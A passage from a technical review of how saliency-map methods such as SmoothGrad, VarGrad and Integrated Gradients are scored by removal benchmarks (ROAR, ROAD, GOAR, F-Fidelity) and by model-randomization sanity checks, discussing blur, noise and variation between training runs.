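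SmoothGrad-Squared removes the sign and does well with Guided Backpropagation. Rong and colleagues list this combination among the best four of their eight methods under ROAD when the top-ranked pixels are removed first. The other three are VarGrad on Guided Backpropagation, Integrated Gradients, and Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad. But they also list VarGrad on Guided Backpropagation among the methods that perform badly in both removal orders. They probably meant plain SmoothGrad there, since its figures fit that description.

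So ROAD gives no general verdict on averaging. It favours the plain mean with Integrated Gradients and squaring with Guided Backpropagation.

### What eight methods can support

Across all eight methods, the correction changes the rankings less than the reversal for Integrated Gradients suggests. When the most salient pixels are removed first, the ROAR and ROAD rankings have a correlation of 0.66 on CIFAR-10 and 0.61 on Food-101.

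The comparison also covers only eight methods, so the correlation between a single pair of rankings has to exceed about 0.74 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. Rong and colleagues compared rankings at several deletion levels, but these comparisons all use the same maps and aren't independent. The small errors they report, around 0.01, come from repeating the runs with those maps, so they don't measure how much the result would vary with other networks, datasets or explanation methods. The eight methods are also related, since they combine two base methods with four treatments.

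The most important omission is the raw gradient. It is the usual base method for SmoothGrad, and squaring gave it some of the largest gains in ROAR. Results for Integrated Gradients may not carry over to it. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) measured both methods with ROAD, scoring each by the average drop in the model's performance. On normally trained networks, the raw gradient scored 0.20 on CIFAR-10 and 0.13 on ImageNette, while Integrated Gradients scored 0.42 and 0.33. Averaging therefore starts from a much better ranking with Integrated Gradients than with the raw gradient.

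Image size also matters, because a CIFAR-10 picture is only 32 pixels wide and a few neighbouring pixels can cover a large part of the object. ROAD's fill works best for small or scattered holes and produces a blurred patch in large ones, so ROAD may still favour some mask shapes over others.

### Scores from later studies

Park and colleagues compared plain SmoothGrad with other saliency methods on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10, using both ROAR and a version of ROAD with retraining. The saliency methods were almost impossible to tell apart, especially on the first two datasets, and all of them did worse than random rankings. In some settings, then, ROAD's fill didn't solve the problem it was designed for.

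Their explanation is that a pixel keeps its full information until the test deletes it, and a retrained network may need only a few intact pixels. They illustrate this with artificial data of 64 numbers per example, centred on +1 in one class and −1 in the other. The correct map points along the difference between the classes. When they mixed increasing amounts of noise into this map, neither ROAR nor ROAD detected any loss of quality.

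This is weaker evidence against ROAD than it looks. The 64 numbers are equally informative by construction, so no ranking of them is better than another, and a test of rankings should score every ranking the same. Park and colleagues concede that deleting pixels is acceptable if the aim is to rank them by importance.

Their alternative, GOAR, subtracts the map from the image instead of deleting pixels, then uses a diffusion model, an image generator that removes noise, to make the result more like a natural picture before retraining. The raw gradient and SmoothGrad consistently scored highest on this test. When Park and colleagues left out the diffusion step, every method again fell below the random control, because the new networks learned to recognise the subtracted pattern. The class can evidently leak through traces of a map other than deleted pixels.

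*Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey, compares rankings from Earth-observation and climate research, including those from ROAR on BigEarthNet, a collection of satellite images, and ROAD on simulated climate data. SmoothGrad often ranked relatively high on faithfulness, while Integrated Gradients often ranked low.

In *Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad*, Essafouri, Raynaud and colleagues (2026) used an adapted version of ROAD to score SmoothGrad and VarGrad on a weather-forecasting network. The network predicts the weather over France one hour ahead, and they fed its output back in to forecast five hours ahead. The maps show which parts of the high-altitude wind field influenced the predicted rain around Paris in 100 cases of heavy rain from 2023. Each averaged map used 20 noisy copies, with noise at 20% of the range of the wind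 values.

A forecast has no classification accuracy, so they scored ROAD as a series of wins and losses. At each level from 1% to 15%, they removed the highest-ranked grid points and filled them in from their neighbours with added noise. The map scored a win if this changed the rain forecast more than five random masks of the same size did on average. The final score is roughly the share of levels the map won. The table also gives the Gini index, which is high when a map concentrates its scores on a few points.

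| Map | ROAD, 1 hour | ROAD, 5 hours | Gini index, 1 hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.810 | 0.739 | 0.628 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.809 | 0.757 | 0.539 |
| VarGrad | 0.809 | 0.740 | 0.871 |

The standard errors of the ROAD scores are between about 0.01 and 0.02, so the mean, the variance and Integrated Gradients are effectively tied. All three beat random masks at most levels.

Essafouri and colleagues had expected averaging to cause problems here. They found that noise changes the position of the highlighted regions, not just their brightness. At noise levels that worsened the forecast by less than 1%, the centre of the map shifted by 10 to 15 kilometres on average, and averaging maps whose highlights lie in different places blurs them. Their own method, WassersteinGrad, combines the maps while allowing for these shifts. It scored 0.762 at five hours, 0.005 above SmoothGrad and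 well within the error.

The win-or-loss scoring may be too coarse to detect a difference, since a map that barely beats the random masks gets the same credit as one that changes the forecast ten times as much. SmoothGrad and VarGrad have the same one-hour score to three decimal places, although VarGrad concentrates its saliency values on far fewer points.

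## Do removal benchmarks reward blurry maps?

A mask can score extremely well on ROAR without any connection to the classifier, as long as it deletes pixels in one piece. Song and colleagues showed this on CUB-200, a dataset of photographs of 200 bird species. One of their masks deletes pixels scattered at random, and the other deletes a single rectangle of the same area in a random position. These are the accuracies, in per cent, of networks retrained on the damaged photographs:

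| Pixels deleted | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered pixels | 75.56 | 72.69 | 70.99 | 67.72 | 61.95 |
| One rectangle | 65.86 | 43.84 | 28.15 | 17.05 | 5.33 |

Neither mask depends on a model, so the gap of almost 57 points at 90% comes from shape alone. A rectangle with the picture's proportions that covers 90% of its area spans 95% of its width and height, leaving only thin strips at the edges.

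Song and colleagues blurred finished saliency maps to test whether shape alone can also improve a map's score. They first posted their paper in 2023 and revised it for a workshop at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference.

### What blurring can and cannot add

Their argument rests on the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. Processing data without going back to its source can't add information about that source. Editing a witness statement without speaking to the witness again may make it clearer, but can't add more of what the witness saw.

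Here the source is the model together with the explanation method, which Song and colleagues call $Z$. If $A$ is a map of image $X$ and $\tilde A$ is the same map after blurring, then

$$I(Z; \tilde A \mid X) \le I(Z; A \mid X)$$

For a given image, the blurred map contains no more information about the model than the original map, and the same is true of the mask and damaged image that ROAR makes from the blurred map. But ROAR measures how much information about the class remains in the damaged image, and the limit doesn't apply to that information. Blurring could therefore improve a ROAR score while the information about the model stays the same or shrinks.

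Song and colleagues prove that this can happen, using an image of two pixels. Each pixel is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the class is the value of pixel 1. The model is equally likely to rely on either pixel, and the map gives the higher score to the one it relies on, with scores of (2, 1) for pixel 1 and (1, 2) for pixel 2. ROAR sets the higher-ranked pixel to 0.

If that is pixel 1, the class is lost. If it is pixel 2, the class is still there. A retrained network sees a mixture of both cases, and the best it can do is 75% accuracy:

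- A quarter of the images are (1, 0), which occurs only if pixel 1 survived, so the class is certain.
- Another quarter are (0, 1), where pixel 1 is gone and the network has to guess.
- The remaining half are (0, 0), where guessing class 0 is right three times out of four.

Now replace the first score with the sum of the two scores, and the second with slightly less than the sum. Both maps become, say, (3, 2.9). The processed map is the same whichever pixel the model relies on, so it contains no information about the model. But ROAR now always deletes pixel 1, so the best possible accuracy falls to 50% and the ROAR score improves.

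This works only because pixel 1 holds the class. If pixel 2 held it, the same processing would raise the accuracy to 100% and ruin the score. The example proves that ROAR can reward a loss of information, but not that it usually does.

The inequality also doesn't rule out that a processed map can be more faithful than the original. Reversing the sign of every score turns the worst possible ranking into the best without adding or removing information. In the control experiment of Hooker and colleagues, squaring a single map improved all three base methods, even though squaring only discards the signs. If the grain in a map is random error, blurring could also produce a better ranking from the same information.

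SmoothGrad runs the model again on every noisy copy and collects gradients that the raw map doesn't contain. The inequality therefore doesn't limit what an averaged map can reveal compared with a raw one. It applies only to the last step, which averages many maps into one.

### Blurring real maps

Song and colleagues processed finished maps in two ways. A Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of one pixel replaced each score with a weighted average of nearby scores. Max-pooling replaced each score with the highest in the surrounding 3×3 block, so isolated bright pixels grew into small squares.

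They tested nine maps, including controls that ignore the model, on CIFAR-10, CUB-200 and SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. With 10%, 30% and 50% of the pixels deleted, that gives 81 comparisons for each kind of processing. Accuracy, averaged over five runs, fell in most of them, which counts as an improvement:

| Test | Improved by max-pooling | Improved by Gaussian blur |
|---|---|---|
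| ROAR | 74 of 81 | 76 of 81 |
| ROAD | 76 of 81 | 78 of 81 |

If processing made no difference, about half the comparisons would show an improvement. The 81 comparisons aren't independent, because each map appears at three deletion levels, and the counts don't show how large the improvements were. Song and colleagues say that individual differences can be small and that processing was most effective on CUB-200. Grad-CAM was an exception, with inconclusive results on every dataset. Its maps come from a coarse grid inside the network, so a slight blur hardly changes them.

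ROAD doesn't remove the effect, probably because its fill repairs scattered gaps better than large holes.

Song and colleagues measured blur by the total variation of the masks, which is the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels. For a yes/no mask, this is the number of borders between deleted and kept pixels. Four deleted pixels have 8 of these borders if they form a square and 16 if they lie apart. Blurrier maps produce masks with lower total variation.

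Across the unprocessed maps, total variation explained 82% to 85% of the variance in ROAR accuracy on CIFAR-10, 90% to 95% on SVHN and 90% to 92% on CUB-200. Each figure comes from a line fitted to only a handful of methods. The figures also don't separate shape from quality, because an object is usually one connected region, and a map that correctly finds the parts a classifier uses may have few borders too. The blurring experiment is better evidence because it changes the shape of the mask without adding information about the model.

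### How much of the lead could be shape?

SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad have the largest leads on ROAR, and Hooker and colleagues noticed that both tend to delete whole objects. A simple calculation suggests why. Suppose that the gradients of neighbouring pixels on an object have a mean of zero and about the same variance. A single squared gradient is a poor estimate of that variance. If the gradients are normally distributed, the squared gradient's standard deviation is 1.4 times its mean, so a map of single squared gradients is still speckled.

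The benchmark uses 15 noisy copies, and the average of 15 independent squares has a standard deviation of only 0.37 times its mean, so neighbouring pixels get similar scores and disappear together. In a signed average, positive and negative pixels remain mixed, and a signed ranking puts them at opposite ends. This would explain why neither squaring alone nor signed averaging alone produced the large effect in ROAR.

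So the compact masks could be a by-product of averaging squares, but they could still be informative because the strength of the gradients is a property of the model.

The rectangle gives a rough idea of how much damage shape can do. The closest comparison is with the results of Hooker and colleagues on Birdsnap, which also consists of bird photographs. The table shows how much of the accuracy under scattered random deletion remains when the same number of pixels is deleted in another way:

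| Pixels deleted | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random rectangle, CUB-200 | 87% | 60% | 40% | 25% | 9% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared, Birdsnap | 71% | 70% | 65% | 55% | 33% |

When 30% or more of the image is removed, a randomly placed rectangle lowers accuracy more than SmoothGrad-Squared does, so shape alone could account for SmoothGrad-Squared's whole lead at those levels. At 10%, SmoothGrad-Squared lowers accuracy by more than twice as much as the rectangle. VarGrad's figures are similar, with 69% accuracy remaining at 10% removal and 24% at 90%. Compactness can't fully explain the lead at 10%, which suggests that these maps also locate the bird, or the parts of it that distinguish one species from another.

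A map that finds the bird still may not show what the classifier uses. The comparison is also rough because the datasets differ, Song and colleagues started from networks pretrained on ImageNet while Hooker and colleagues trained from scratch, and real masks are less compact than a rectangle.

Other results also suggest that mask shape affects scores but doesn't fully determine them. The lead disappears in Keep And Retrain, which favours scattered selections. But when Rong and colleagues tested averaged Integrated Gradients on CIFAR-10 with ROAD's fill, plain SmoothGrad beat both the squared and the variance versions. If removal benchmarks generally rewarded blur, those two versions should have won, provided their masks were more compact there too.

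Song and colleagues have shown that a ROAR score can improve without any new information about the model. They haven't shown that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad lead only because of blur. They don't advise against using ROAR, but they recommend reporting total variation next to the score. A more direct test would be to blur plain SmoothGrad until its masks were as smooth as those of SmoothGrad-Squared, then compare the two.

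### Filtering out the grain

The closest thing to that test comes from Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023), in *Saliency Strikes Back*, who filtered the finest spatial detail out of the gradients before combining them into maps. They scored the maps on the original network, without retraining. One half of the score comes from adding pixels to a blank image in ranked order, where the class probability should rise quickly. The other half comes from deleting them in the same order, where it should fall quickly. Their score is the first result minus the second, and higher is better. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, they found:

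| Map | Unfiltered | Filtered |
|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| VarGrad | 0.36 | 0.35 |

Filtering lifts plain SmoothGrad to the level of the squared and variance versions, which gain nothing from it. Removing fine detail can therefore reproduce the whole advantage of squaring on this test. The result doesn't carry over directly to ROAR, because this test doesn't retrain the model. Muzellec and colleagues also chose the filter strength to maximise this score, although they used a separate set of 1,280 images.

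They reach almost the opposite conclusion to Song and colleagues. They think the fine detail is noise and that removing it repairs the map. In a test that involved no deletion, the filtered gradient predicted the model's output near an image almost as well as the full gradient, and much better than a gradient of zeros or a shuffled one.

They also traced much of the fine detail to the network's max-pooling layers, which keep only the largest of several neighbouring values. The backward pass sends all of the gradient to that value's position, which leaves a checkerboard pattern. An untrained ResNet-50 showed a similar trend, and replacing max-pooling with average-pooling reduced it. At least some of the fine detail therefore comes from the architecture rather than from anything the network has learned.

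This makes it more plausible that smoothing produces a better ranking, but removal tests could still reward smoothing when it doesn't. A random rectangle scores well on ROAR even though it isn't computed from a gradient, so its score can't come from reducing gradient noise.

Another test in their study seems to have the opposite bias. It deletes random sets of pixels and checks whether the sets with higher total saliency cause larger drops in the model's output. Filtering hardly changed the results, and SmoothGrad went from 0.45 to 0.44. Muzellec and colleagues attribute this to the test itself, because random maps with more fine detail scored higher on it. If they are right, the choice of test partly determines whether smooth or grainy maps score better.

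### Controlling for shape

One remedy is to compare a map with a control that has the same texture. *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations* (2020) uses maps that the same method produced for other images. These maps have similar spatial frequencies and pixel values. A SmoothGrad-Squared map would then be compared with other SmoothGrad-Squared maps, so compactness alone would not improve its score. But photographers tend to put objects near the centre, so a map from another image may still cover part of the object.

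Another remedy is to delete patches of a fixed size instead of single pixels. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* adapts ROAR in this way and finds that a vision transformer, unlike a ResNet-50, behaves much the same with or without ROAR's retraining step. Using patches removes the finest differences between masks, but the deleted patches can still be clustered or scattered, depending on the map.

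*F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) fine-tunes the classifier once instead of training a new network for every method. The fine-tuning images have up to 10% of their pixels deleted at random, so the classifier gets used to gaps without learning any particular method's mask shapes. On CIFAR-100, deleting 10% of the pixels cut the accuracy of the original ResNet from 73% to 42%, while the fine-tuned network stayed at 73%.

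The test then deletes a random half of the top-ranked pixels, up to a limit of 10% of the image. If the top-ranked pixels cover half the image, the test deletes only one in five of them. Intact pixels therefore remain throughout even a compact region, which should reduce the advantage of blurry maps.

Zheng and colleagues used SmoothGrad-Squared to check removal benchmarks, not to find out whether averaging helps. They mixed increasing amounts of random noise into its maps to make six versions with a known correct order. When they deleted the top-ranked pixels, F-Fidelity recovered this order perfectly on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, while ROAR's rank correlation with it was 0.66 and 0.83, respectively. But the added noise makes a map less smooth as well as less informative, so a test that measured only smoothness could also get the order right.

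In their Grad-CAM results on CIFAR-100, ROAR ranked the degraded maps almost exactly backwards, with the noisiest on top. Noise should break up the smooth blobs of a Grad-CAM map, so ROAR seems to have scored the more scattered masks higher. Properties other than blur clearly affect a ROAR score. F-Fidelity got the direction right but not the full order, with a correlation of 0.60.

Park and colleagues avoid masks in GOAR, which subtracts the map from the image and cleans up the result with a diffusion model. A small example illustrates their objection to all-or-nothing deletion. Suppose two images differ by 1 in the first pixel and by 2 in the second. One map scores these pixels 1 and 2, and another scores them 2 and 1. If either difference is enough to tell the images apart, a network fails only after both pixels are deleted, so ROAR gives the two maps the same result.

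They also tested tabular data with a simple model whose important features they knew. On Adult, a set of census records, GOAR scores correlated at 0.97 with how well each method found those features. For ROAR the correlation was −0.75, so better explanations tended to score worse. A table has no neighbouring pixels to blur, so ROAR can also misrank methods for reasons other than blurring.

GOAR placed both the raw gradient and plain SmoothGrad at the top, so it doesn't clearly show whether averaging helps or hurts. It may also be poorly suited to this question. Park and colleagues intend the diffusion model to remove the noise in a map, so much of the noise that distinguishes the two maps may be gone before retraining starts. They also warn that the diffusion model may fail to remove smooth traces of a map. A retrained network could learn the class from these traces, which would count against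 smooth maps.

The comparison did not include SmoothGrad-Squared or VarGrad, and GOAR doesn't suit either method. Their scores are never negative, so subtracting the scores from an image would darken every important pixel, including those where darkening raises the class score.

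## Randomizing the model: sanity checks

Removal tests alter the image and measure how the classifier responds. Adebayo and colleagues instead replaced the network's learned weights with random numbers and measured how much the saliency maps changed. A map that stays the same can't explain anything the network learned. Raw gradient and SmoothGrad maps changed substantially, while Guided Backpropagation maps, which look the sharpest, barely changed. But the similarity measures behind these results favour noisy maps, so the tests can't show whether averaging makes a map more faithful.

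### Three ways to undo the training

Adebayo and colleagues used three procedures:

- **Cascading randomization** starts at the layer that outputs the class scores and works down towards the image, replacing the weights of one layer after another. Inception v3 takes 17 steps, after which nothing remains of the training.
- **Independent randomization** replaces the weights of a single layer and keeps the trained weights everywhere else. It shows which layers a map depends on.
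- **Label randomization** shuffles the labels of the training images and trains a new network on them until its training accuracy exceeds 95%. The shuffled labels follow no pattern, so the network can only memorise them, and on new images it does no better than guessing.

They then compared the maps of the intact and the altered network for the same image, using four measures. Each is 1 for identical maps and about 0 for unrelated ones:

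- Signed rank correlation compares the order of the pixels from most negative to most positive.
- Absolute rank correlation compares their order by magnitude.
- SSIM compares average level, contrast and pattern within small windows of the two maps.
- The HOG measure compares the directions of the edges visible in the maps.

### Which maps changed

The raw gradient map changed as Adebayo and colleagues randomized more of the network's weights. The Guided Backpropagation map did not change on any network or dataset, however many weights they randomized. They also tested Guided Backpropagation on an Inception v4 network that estimates children's ages from bone X-rays. The maps from the trained network and from one with completely random weights were virtually indistinguishable.

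For Integrated Gradients, the result depended on the measure. The shape of a junco in one picture stayed visible after several rounds of randomization, and the absolute rank correlation stayed high. But the signed correlation dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. Integrated Gradients multiplies the gradients by the image, so the bird's shape persists even when the signs become arbitrary.

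SmoothGrad changed along with the raw gradient, and Adebayo and colleagues say both changed substantially after label randomization. They also plot VarGrad for a small MNIST network, but they don't mention it in their written conclusions.

VarGrad can fail a model randomization test. On a linear model, its map is zero everywhere whatever the weights are, so randomizing the weights doesn't change it, whereas the SmoothGrad map changes completely. VarGrad may well pass on deep networks, which aren't linear, but SmoothGrad passing the test doesn't show that VarGrad will.

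### Outlines from an untrained network

Even an untrained network can produce a map with recognisable outlines. Adebayo and colleagues explain this with a simple network that slides one 3×3 filter over a grey image, passes each result through a ReLU and sums the outputs. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nearby ReLUs are on. They are all on or all off in a uniform patch of the image, so every pixel there gets the same gradient. The gradient changes at an edge, where only some are on. The map therefore traces edges even when the filter's weights are random. On this network, the maps from the raw gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation all resembled the output of an edge detector.

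Averaging doesn't remove these outlines. Noise in the image leaves each ReLU on in some copies and off in others, so SmoothGrad in effect replaces its on-or-off state with the fraction of copies in which it is on. This fraction varies gradually with the filter's output, which gives a smoother picture of the same edges. An averaged map can therefore look object-shaped partly because of the photograph and the network's architecture.

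### What a pass can show

These tests are useful because a map that ignores the model's weights fails them, but passing shows only that a map depends on the weights in some way.

Passing the randomization test is necessary for faithfulness, but very bad maps can pass it too. Suppose we shuffle the pixels of every map a saliency method produces, using the same random shuffle each time. The maps now highlight the wrong pixels, but the rank correlation between the trained and randomized networks' maps stays exactly the same, because both maps are shuffled in the same way. Reversing the sign of every score also leaves the rank correlation unchanged, even though it reverses the order of the pixels when they are ranked by signed score.

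Researchers still infer too much from the result. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports a low correlation between its model's maps before and after randomization, and takes this as a sign that the highlighted regions are the ones the model uses. But the shuffled maps would have had an equally low rank correlation.

### Why noisy maps pass most easily

Adebayo and colleagues checked their similarity measures by comparing the raw gradient maps of 50 ImageNet images with random noise. All four average scores were within 0.002 of zero. This confirmed that a high score indicates real similarity. It also showed that a method that returned fresh random noise every time would do almost perfectly on the tests, because they count low similarity as success.

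Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network* Explanations, prove that this is a general property of the measures. For two windows $A$ and $B$ at the same position in the two maps, SSIM is the product of two factors:

$$\text{level} = \frac{c_1 + 2ab}{c_1 + a^2 + b^2}, \qquad \text{pattern} = \frac{c_2 + 2\,\mathrm{cov}(A,B)}{c_2 + \mathrm{var}(A) + \mathrm{var}(B)}$$

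Here $a$ and $b$ are the mean scores in the two windows, $\mathrm{cov}$ and $\mathrm{var}$ are covariance and variance, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are constants. If the covariance can't be negative, SSIM is lowest when the covariance is zero, and independent noise has zero covariance. Binder and colleagues prove the same for rank correlation. The squared distance between normalized maps has the same problem.

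A small example shows what this means for averaging. Suppose that each pixel's score in a raw gradient map is the sum of three independent parts:

- a shared part with variance 1, such as the outline of the object, which is the same for the trained and the randomized network;
- a learned part with variance 1, which depends on the trained weights and takes unrelated values after randomization;
- noise with variance 8, which is different in every map.

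Only the shared part contributes to the covariance, so the correlation between the two maps is $1/(1+1+8) = 0.1$. If averaging 16 noisy copies reduces the noise variance to 0.5 and leaves the other parts unchanged, the correlation rises to $1/(1+1+0.5) = 0.4$. SSIM gives nearly the same values if the maps have equal means and its constants are small.

| Map | Similarity after randomization | Share of variance from the learned part |
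|---|---|---|
| Pure noise | 0 | 0% |
| Raw gradient | 0.1 | 10% |
| Average of 16 | 0.4 | 40% |
| Edge detector | 1 | 0% |

Averaging has quadrupled the share of the map that reflects what the network learned, but it has also quadrupled the similarity score, and a higher score counts as worse. Pure noise gets the best score and the edge detector the worst, although both contain equally little information about the model.

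Similarity would also rise if averaging made the map worse, so we can't tell from an increase alone whether the map improved. For example, if averaging removed the learned part along with most of the noise, the correlation would be $1/(1+0.5)$, or about 0.67.

Binder and colleagues accept that a map should change with the model. They recommend using the similarity score only to decide whether a method passes, not to choose between two methods that both pass, such as the raw gradient and SmoothGrad.

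### Similarity that ought to remain

Binder and colleagues also object that a faithful map should stay partly the same under cascading randomization, because the procedure randomizes the lower layers last. If those layers don't respond to the smooth surface of a lake, no weights above them can make the network respond to it, so a faithful map gives the lake a low score both before and after the upper layers are randomized.

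Strong activations also tend to stay influential. Binder and colleagues proved a bound for two equally large groups of activations with random weights, where every value in the first group is at least ten times as large as any in the second. When the strong group's total contribution is positive, the weak group's contribution matches or exceeds it at most about 3% of the time. Skip connections, which carry signals around a layer unchanged, preserve even more. In a ResNet-34, class scores still correlated clearly with the originals after one layer's weights were randomized.

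To explain a conflict between tests, Binder and colleagues took 1,000 ImageNet images and replaced the 30 highest-scoring patches of each with blurred copies. Blurring the patches chosen by Guided Backpropagation, which does badly under randomization, lowered the networks' confidence much more than blurring those chosen by the raw gradient or Integrated Gradients. They did not test SmoothGrad.

Guided Backpropagation can score well on removal tests and still fail the sanity checks, so the good score doesn't show that its maps are faithful. Most ImageNet photographs show one prominent object, and removing patches that contain its details hurts almost any classifier. A method that picks out those details can find such patches while depending little on the learned weights.

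### The task, the network and the multiplier

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the outcome also depends on the classification task. An MNIST image is a digit on a blank background, so a trained network should rely on the digit, and a random network may respond to it too. Their maps can then look alike even if the saliency method is faithful to both networks.

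They therefore built tasks in which the trained network has to ignore part of what a random one responds to:

- They deleted the bottom half of some MNIST digits and trained a network to say whether the half was missing.
- They added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit, then trained one network to name the addition and another to name the digit. Both reached 99% accuracy.
- They placed two small ImageNet pictures together, such as an espresso and a baboon, where only one determined the label. A ResNet-18 reached about 77% accuracy.

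Guided Backpropagation and the raw gradient passed on all of these tasks. In the espresso example, the trained network's maps highlighted only the espresso, while a random network's maps highlighted both pictures. Yona and Greenfeld judged the maps by eye, but their examples are enough to refute the claim that Guided Backpropagation ignores the weights altogether. They conclude that the check may be too weak to distinguish between existing methods. A saliency method can evidently fail on one task and pass on another, so SmoothGrad's pass on standard image datasets doesn't guarantee a pass elsewhere.

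The test result also depends on the network. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) combines SmoothGrad with Guided Backpropagation to make maps for networks that draw boxes around objects. In its examples, the maps for one of these detectors, Faster R-CNN, fail the randomization test.

Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, studied the step in Integrated Gradients that multiplies the gradients by the difference between the input and the baseline. Without this multiplication, the maps of an Inception network looked random from the third randomized layer on, and their SSIM with the original map was about half what it was with the multiplication. They also compared Integrated Gradients with and without SmoothGrad on MNIST after label randomization. Both versions kept the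 structure of the input with the multiplication and showed almost no trace of it without. A user who adds SmoothGrad to Integrated Gradients should therefore check the map without the multiplication before attributing its shape to the network.

### A revised test that averages first

In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) tried to remove the advantage that noisy maps have. In their Smooth Model Parameter Randomisation Test (Smooth MPRT), they make 50 noisy copies of each image, average the maps separately for the trained and randomized networks, and compare the two averages. They also randomize the layers starting with the one nearest the image, so that intact lower layers can't preserve the map.

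When the method under test is the raw gradient, this averaging is SmoothGrad, so comparing the revised test with the same test on single maps shows directly how averaging affects the score. On ImageNet, with a VGG-16 (an older convolutional network) and a ResNet-18, SSIM rose strongly for the raw gradient, which counts as a worse result. It also rose strongly for SmoothGrad, where the test adds a second round of noise. If both rounds have the same strength, the combination equals SmoothGrad with about 1.4 times the noise. For Guided Backpropagation, SSIM hardly changed.

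The objection of Binder and colleagues predicts this pattern, but the effect on the comparison between methods was small. The largest SSIM difference between any two methods fell from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18, so removing noise closed only about a tenth of the gap. Averaging more copies would probably not have closed it much further, because the scores levelled off at around 50 copies and Hedström and colleagues tried up to 300. Noise exaggerates the lead of gradient maps over methods such as Guided Backpropagation, but most of that lead seems to have other causes.

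Their other proposal, Efficient MPRT, doesn't compare the two maps pixel by pixel. It sorts the scores of each map into bins, computes the entropy of the resulting histogram and measures how much the entropy rises, in relative terms, when all the weights become random:

$$\text{eMPRT} = \frac{\text{entropy after} - \text{entropy before}}{\text{entropy before}}$$

When randomization makes the network's output more disordered, a faithful map should become more disordered too. Pure noise no longer scores best, because its entropy is about the same before and after randomization. But a histogram doesn't record where the scores lie, so shuffling a map's pixels doesn't change its result here either. Across ten saliency methods and four combinations of network and dataset, no method was consistently best.

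### Variation between training runs

Comparing a trained network with a randomized one is an extreme test. A more realistic test compares networks that have all learned the task equally well. Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023), in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, trained 30 networks of the same architecture on the same data, varying only the random starting weights and the random choices during training. Their ResNet-18s for Imagenette all reached 87.4% to 89.1% accuracy, but their raw gradient maps for the same picture differed considerably. For one picture of a golf ball, the areas that single networks highlighted hardly overlapped with those in the average map.

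To measure this, they computed the mean map $\mu$ over the 30 networks and the standard deviation $s$ at each pixel, and divided the overall size of one by the other:

$$\text{signal-to-noise ratio} = \frac{\|\mu\|}{\|s\|}$$

A ratio below 1 means the differences between networks are larger than the pattern they share. Woerl and colleagues applied SmoothGrad on top of Integrated Gradients, so the last two columns are the relevant ones to compare.

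| Network and dataset | Raw gradient | Integrated Gradients | Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19, CIFAR-10 | 0.436 | 0.612 | 0.627 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.555 | 0.742 | 0.789 |
| ResNet-101, CIFAR-10 | 0.435 | 0.744 | 0.878 |
| VGG19, Imagenette | 0.585 | 0.725 | 0.724 |
| ResNet-18, Imagenette | 0.589 | 0.695 | 0.681 |
| ResNet-101, Imagenette | 0.444 | 0.577 | 0.470 |

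SmoothGrad raised the ratio on CIFAR-10, most clearly for ResNet-101. On the larger Imagenette pictures, it left the ratio unchanged for two networks and lowered it for the third. The small differences may be due to chance, since Woerl and colleagues used only 50 images for SmoothGrad. Every ratio in the table is below 1. Among the methods they tested, only Grad-CAM had a ratio above 1, and its maps are much coarser.

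SmoothGrad is meant to remove meaningless fluctuation, and it does reduce fluctuation between the maps of nearly identical images. But here, most of the variation between maps from equally good networks remained after averaging. An averaged map can therefore look clean even when much of its content depends on chance in training.

That doesn't make it unfaithful. Woerl and colleagues suggest that some of the variation arises because the networks focus on different features of the same class. If one network recognises a dog by its ears and another by its coat, two faithful maps have to differ. The surviving variation could reflect such differences, or it could be noise that SmoothGrad failed to remove, and the ratio would be the same either way. But the results do show that one network's averaged map is not a reliable account of what distinguishes a class in the data.

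Ye and Farnia found a clearer benefit when they trained networks on different halves of ImageNet. Averaging doubled the overlap between the networks' top-ranked pixels, but they applied it to raw gradients. Integrated Gradients already averages over many points between the baseline and the image, so SmoothGrad may add less to it.

### Averaging over models

Woerl and colleagues average the maps of many separately trained networks to remove the variation between training runs. The signal-to-noise ratio grows with the square root of the number of networks, so averaging 30 raises it about 5.5 times. For SmoothGrad on the Imagenette ResNet-18s, that would raise the ratio from 0.68 to about 3.7.

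Averaging the networks' raw gradient maps gives the raw gradient map of an ensemble that averages their class scores, because the mean of the gradients is the gradient of the mean score. The averaged map explains this ensemble, whereas SmoothGrad explains a smoothed version of one network. The averaged map therefore suits the scientist in Ye and Farnia's comparison, but not the engineer. Averaging over models also requires training dozens of networks, and it can't remove errors that all of them share, such as the raw gradient missing a feature whose effect has levelled off.

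*NoiseGrad*, from Bykov, Hedström and colleagues (2021), needs no retraining. It multiplies each weight of the trained network by a random number close to 1 and computes a map with the altered network, then repeats this and averages the maps. FusionGrad adds noise to the image as well. Bykov and colleagues choose the weight noise so that the network loses about 5% of its accuracy above chance. The altered networks are all variations on the trained one, so they can't substitute for networks that learned to use different features.

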